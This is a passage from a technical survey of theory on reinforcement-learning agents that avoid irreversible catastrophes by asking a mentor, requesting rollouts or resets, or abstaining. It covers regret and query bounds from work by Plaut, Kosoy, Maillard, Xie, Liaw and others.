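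Any of these errors could be fatal, so in the second reduction the agent checks the predicted action before taking it. It looks for a state within distance ε of the current one where it asked the mentor and the mentor took that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. In each remaining error, the agent copies an action the mentor took in a state at most ε away, so the error adds at most Lε to the probability of a catastrophe. With ε = 0.001, the 158 errors together add at most 0.158. The check requires roughly 2,000 more questions, because the agent has to cover the line with answers for both actions.

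This method needs both prediction and similarity. Prediction limits the number of errors, but a single error could still do great damage. Similarity limits the damage from each error, but an agent that relied on it alone could add 0.001 to the total damage at each of a million steps.

The third reduction keeps the same algorithm and shows that it also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues again split regret into action-based and state-based parts. The agent makes few errors, so the action-based part is small. For the state-based part, the agent and the mentor start in the same state, and each error moves the probabilities of their later states apart by at most Lε. These probabilities therefore never differ by more than 0.158, so the state-based loss is at most 0.158 units per step, or about 158,000 units in all. With a trillion steps and new settings for k and ε, the same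 calculation gives a loss of 0.005 per step, and the agent asks the mentor about once in a thousand steps.

The general theorem sets $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. The regret is then of order

$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d \log T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the expected number of questions is of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{diam}^n]\right).$$

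Here diam is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits, and d measures how hard the class of possible mentor policies is to learn. If d is the *Littlestone dimension*, which bounds the errors of the best predictor even when an adversary picks the states, the terms with σ vanish. If d is the *VC dimension*, a less demanding measure, the theorem requires that no set of states be more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed baseline distribution. The VC dimension can be finite when the Littlestone dimension is not. If the mentor turns back at some unknown point on a line, for example, the class of possible policies has VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension.

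Both bounds are sublinear if diam doesn't grow too fast, but the dimension makes a great difference. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimension n | Growth of regret and questions | Steps until both average 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | $10^4$ |
| 2 | $T^{5/6}$ | $10^6$ |
| 5 | $T^{11/12}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | $T^{21/22}$ | $10^{22}$ |

These rates come from the agent having to cover an n-dimensional space with experience, not from traps. The agent has to do the same in the infinite MDPs studied earlier by Ortner and Ryabko, where it can always recover, and Plaut and colleagues note that the regret bound there has exactly the same exponent.

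The requirement that the class be learnable can't be dropped. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues proved that in general, even with local generalization, any algorithm that asks the mentor for help at a vanishing rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in some cases where the mentor would certainly avoid one.

### Rollouts and resets

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the agent specify a policy and request a *rollout*, a trial run of that policy that shows the agent the resulting transitions. In a large class of multichain MDPs, the agent's regret grows like √T, and it needs only about log T transitions from rollouts. These rates are far better than $T^{3/4}$, but the results are hard to compare because Maillard and colleagues assume finitely many states and their bounds contain a parameter that roughly measures how bad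 an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the worst case this parameter makes both the regret and the number of rollouts linear in T.

The helper in this setting needs no expertise. It only has to be able to try what the agent chooses. An accurate simulator would work, and so would a second robot that the owner is prepared to lose.

Xie and colleagues let the agent make the mistake and ask for help afterwards. Their agent learns to recognise irreversible states, which it can't recover from by itself. When it predicts that it is in one, it calls a person, who resets the environment and says which of the recent states were already irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search can find the first one in a run of 10,000 steps with about 14 questions. On simulated object-handling tasks, the agent needed around 100 interventions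 in three million steps. The method works for an object that has rolled off a table, because a person can put it back even though the robot can't.

### What the mentor has to be like

The three agents that learn from a mentor's choices make different demands on the mentor and promise different things in return.

| Agent | The mentor must | The guarantee compares the agent with |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's | never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally, in every state | the best policy, from the start |
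| Mentee | follow a policy that the agent considers possible | the mentor, from the agent's own history |
| Plaut and colleagues' | follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | the mentor, from the start |

Kosoy makes the strongest assumption, that the mentor literally never makes a fatal mistake. The agent treats any action the mentor might take as safe, so Kosoy's theorem excludes hypotheses in which the mentor might make such a mistake. But people slip, and a realistic hypothesis about a human mentor would give every action some small probability, perhaps one in 10,000. If all the hypotheses did so, the agent would treat every action as safe and never delegate. A designer could instead require a probability clearly above the rate of slips, but then the mentor must also take good actions more often than it slips, and the theorem doesn't cover this variant.

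If the agent wrongly assumes in its hypotheses that the mentor is perfect, the danger is limited to the times when the agent delegates. If the mentor makes a fatal mistake in one of every 10,000 delegations on average, the risk over 458 delegations is about 4.5%.

Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes mistakes, and their agent learns to make them too. If the mentor goes to Hell, an agent that follows has no regret. If the mentor runs a one in a thousand risk of ruin every day, the agent can have almost no regret and still have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 days. "Sublinear regret in multichain MDPs" therefore means approaching the mentor's performance here, whereas in Kosoy's paper the agent has to approach the optimum. A cautious mentor doesn't guarantee progress either. In the example with the untried action, a mentor who always takes the familiar one leaves Plaut and colleagues'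 agent at 1/2 forever, with zero regret.

Cohen and colleagues point out that any human mentor may avoid some dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it. They prefer to let the mentor veto risky actions where possible, since this interferes least with an otherwise successful agent. But when the mentor can't recognise the danger, it is safer for the mentor to choose the action than to approve or reject the agent's choice.

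The mentor must also be competent wherever the agent asks for help. A surgeon who never gets into a certain kind of trouble may have little idea how to get out of it, but an agent may ask for help in that situation. This is why Kosoy's condition covers every state, including those the mentor would never reach alone. All three models also let the mentor act before anything else happens, so they don't fit a backup driver who needs two seconds to understand the road.

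### When two states count as similar

Kosoy's agent and Mentee generalise through their hypotheses, which must include the truth about both the environment and the mentor. Plaut and colleagues replace most of this requirement with a measure of distance between states. Their agent needs to measure how far the present state is from earlier states in which it asked for help, but it doesn't need to know L or how the states are encoded. They acknowledge that it must measure this distance perfectly, and that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is a major open problem.

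Plaut and colleagues defend local generalization with the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one applies to the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption might fail for an encoding that treats size as a plain number, but they reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart.

The MDP theorem uses a stricter version of the assumption than this example suggests. Suppose a robot's mentor walks towards a cliff and turns round at a certain point. A state where the mentor walks on can be arbitrarily close to one where the mentor turns, so the assumption requires the two actions to have almost the same effect there. If the robot moves exactly as commanded, they lead to different next states, and the left side of the inequality is 1. No finite L is then large enough, even if the cliff is still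 100 metres away and both actions are safe. The assumption can hold if the states on either side of the turning point are some distance apart, or if the effects of the two actions become almost the same near that point.

An encoding can remove the problem by placing any two states in which the mentor acts differently at least 1 apart. The assumption then always holds with L = 1, since the left side can't exceed 1. But the agent would already be able to tell from the distances when the mentor's answer is still valid, which is much of what it was supposed to learn by asking.

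Liaw and Plaut keep a similarity assumption but remove the mentor. At each step, their agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows a ready-made policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that the policy earns a positive reward on one familiar input, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input. It tries the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar input, whose size depends on how much regret the agent can tolerate, and stops using the policy wherever it proves harmful. If the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, regret is sublinear, although the bound again worsens exponentially with the dimension.

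The caution is necessary because an agent that always tries the policy on the first input, however strange, can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough. But caution doesn't help if every input is strange. Suppose an agent will face 1,000 inputs, all at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one, with L = 1. The policy may earn 1 on each of them or lose 999. If the agent never tries the policy, it may forgo 1,000 units, and if it tries once, it may lose 999. Liaw and Plaut conclude that without a mentor to ask, the agent has no safe way to find out and should abstain every time.
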